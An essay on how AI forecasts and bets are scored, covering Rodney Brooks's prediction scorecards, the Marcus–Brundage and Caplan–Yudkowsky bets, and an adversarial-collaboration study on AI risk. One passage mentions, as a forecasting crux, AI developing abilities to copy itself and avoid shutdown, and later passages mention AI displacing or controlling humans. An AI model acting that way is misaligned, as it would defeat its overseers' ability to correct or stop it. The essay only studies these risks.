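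Nobody can tell from these figures whether the writers were overconfident. If they were about half sure of each prediction, they should have expected a result like 48%, but if they were 80% sure, it is a poor result. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because they mostly predict unusual events. That is fair, but it is also a reason to state how likely they thought each event was.

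Many of the missed predictions had the right direction but were too early. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, and by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. If they had also given a probability for each later year, they could have claimed some credit without arguing that only the timing was off.

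### Signs along the way

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* how the two sides looked for *cruxes* that could settle their dispute, meaning questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most.

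In one of their illustrations, a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and names a reassuring event that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as it should be for a rational forecaster. She should write down both revisions, which stops her from lowering her forecast if the event happens but leaving it unchanged if it doesn't.

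One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both sides also found it informative whether their peers had changed their minds. Relying on this sign is risky because people who watch each other can all wait for someone else to change their mind first.

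### An outside judge

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has not changed their wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

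Many of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates, so they can fail only if a milestone arrives early, and one arguably has failed that way. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He didn't count it as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and the cars don't stop everywhere a human driver would. Both objections are true, but the prediction hadn't mentioned remote staff.

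His latest edition makes this harder to defend. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) settled seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. He admitted he had been too optimistic in expecting regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and counted the other six as correct. One of the six was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and in judging it he agreed to count cars with remote help. The looser standard did not change the result, since Waymo was aiming for only ten cities in 2026. If he applied it to the 2032 prediction too, only his complaint about where the cars stop would keep that prediction from counting as a miss. An outside judge would probably have insisted on one standard for both.

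Brooks has also dropped his long tables and will track five new predictions over the decade to 2036. One is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, so the result will depend heavily on what the grader considers pathetic.

The *State of AI Report* has the same weakness and acknowledges it by telling readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion. It marked two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partly right and three as misses. Its accuracy for the year is therefore 20% if partial successes count for nothing, or 45% if each counts as half.

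Bets help because two people who disagree have to settle the wording together. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel that both must approve will decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so AI won't fail merely because no company tried. They later clarified some tasks, for example by requiring success on all 20 test papers in mathematics. Such changes are fair if both sides agree to them while the outcome is still open.

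In some bets, one of the bettors is also the judge. Holden Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, has until the end of 2044 to win $5,000 from Bryan Caplan. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins only if Caplan finds it plausible that one of the agreed changes has happened. Karnofsky and everyone else must therefore trust Caplan to judge honestly.

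### What the odds reveal

Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses the bet, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage should want the bet only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. Because he is so confident, a loss would be strong evidence against his view. Someone who had put 50% on his view and 50% on a rival view that gave him a 10% chance of winning should lower her confidence in his view to 9% if he loses.

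Odds can also mislead. In 2017 Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or indifferent AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. Although the odds look even, Yudkowsky could have accepted the terms as a loan without expecting the world to end, because anyone who can earn 5.5% a year above inflation will double $100 in thirteen years. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that one other person has since taken the same terms, for $250.

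An offer to bet shows less than an accepted bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his AGI forecast, but he does not seem to have accepted, so they have no result to publish.

Numerical terms can make a bet easier to settle. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on whether there would be a crash by the end of 2026. Marcus, who bet against a crash, asked for payment well before the deadline because AI companies' revenue had grown so much.

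### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster wants to turn "AGI by 2030" into a forecast she can learn from. She cares mainly about office work, so she leaves out physical jobs. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI system on public sale completes at least 90% of 300 assignments, which the judges draw at random from real office and freelance work |
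| Standard | No human helps; the work costs no more than a professional would charge; reviewers who don't know who did it rate it at least as good as a typical professional's |
| Deadline | The end of 31 December 2030 |
| If nobody runs the test | The judges decide by June 2031 whether the best system on sale at the deadline would have passed |
| Condition | The forecast is void if the US or Chinese government halts the training of larger models for six months or more before the deadline (10% chance) |
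| Chance of arrival by the end of each year | 2028: 22%; 2029: 37%; 2030: 50%; 2035: 72%; 2050: 85%; later or never: 15% |
| Early sign | By the end of 2028, a system completes half the assignments to the same standard (60% chance) |
| Judges | She names one, a critic names another, and those two choose a third |
| Publication | The judges' grade and reasons, with this table unchanged |

The exact deadline matters because "by 2030" could also mean before 2030 begins, and the forecaster gives the milestone only a 37% chance of arriving that early. The condition that no halt occurs matters too, because without it her forecast is 45%, assuming a halt would prevent the milestone from arriving in time.

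She then commits to raising her forecast for 2030 from 50% to 70% if the early sign appears by the end of 2028, and to lowering it to 20% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 50% (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20), so the revisions are consistent with her current forecast. If she wants to raise her forecast after the sign fails to appear, she will have to explain what else she learned.

Finally, she names a rival view, which gives the milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2030. If she finds the two views equally convincing, a miss should lower her confidence in her own view from 50% to 36%, and a success should raise it to 83%. The miss counts for less because she gave it a 50% chance herself. To learn more from failure, she needs to make bolder forecasts, as Brundage did, or many more of them.

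### Whether forecasting changes minds

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether making forecasts like this moderates people's political views. They recruited volunteers for a tournament lasting many months and randomly assigned them either to forecast or to a control group. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. Harford (2018) reports in *Why good forecasters become better people* that, by the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on several areas of policy and thought their political opponents less extreme.

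Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of forecasters with everyone else. But Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, describes the result as applying to people who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the researchers left out those who lost interest, the remaining forecasters may have been more open-minded from the start. Moderate views also aren't necessarily accurate. Anyone who took a moderate view of AI's mathematical ability in 2024 badly underestimated it.

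The two sides in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their forecasts. After eight weeks, the median forecast of catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among the worried. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their revisions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

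The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments, so laziness and misunderstanding don't explain their disagreement well. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Few events before 2030 could settle a disagreement that large.

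The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so we can't conclude from it that such discussions never work. But the result was much the same in an earlier, larger tournament, where neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described a change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Experiments produce new results during the collaboration, whereas people arguing about 2100 mostly exchange arguments they already know.

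### What precise forecasts leave out

A precise criterion can miss what people care about. Caplan wins his bet with Yudkowsky if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" in 2030, even if AI has killed most of the others or controls the survivors. The bet between Marcus and Brundage may also have this problem, because a system could replace most office workers and still fail. Three of the bet's ten tasks require Pulitzer-, Oscar- or Nobel-caliber work, and AI has to manage at least one of these to reach the required eight.

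Forecasters also tend to choose questions that are easy to grade. Cotra found that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but she noted that she had chosen them partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that answers to many popular forecasting questions, including those about the near-term economic effects of AI, would do little to change estimates of the risk of catastrophe. A community could therefore forecast test scores very well and learn little about the question that worries it most. Keeping a few important questions that need a judge's discretion is worth the extra arguments over grading.

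Forecasters who suspect that their records are poor have little reason to compile and publish them, so the results of Brooks, Cotra and the *State of AI Report* are weak evidence about the average forecaster. Collections by outsiders have a different bias. Taylor found that most of the collected predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect rapid progress. One reader suggested gathering every prediction by about a hundred influential commentators and grading them automatically. Such a collection should also count the predictions that are too vague to grade, because leaving them out would make the commentators who rely on them look better than they should.
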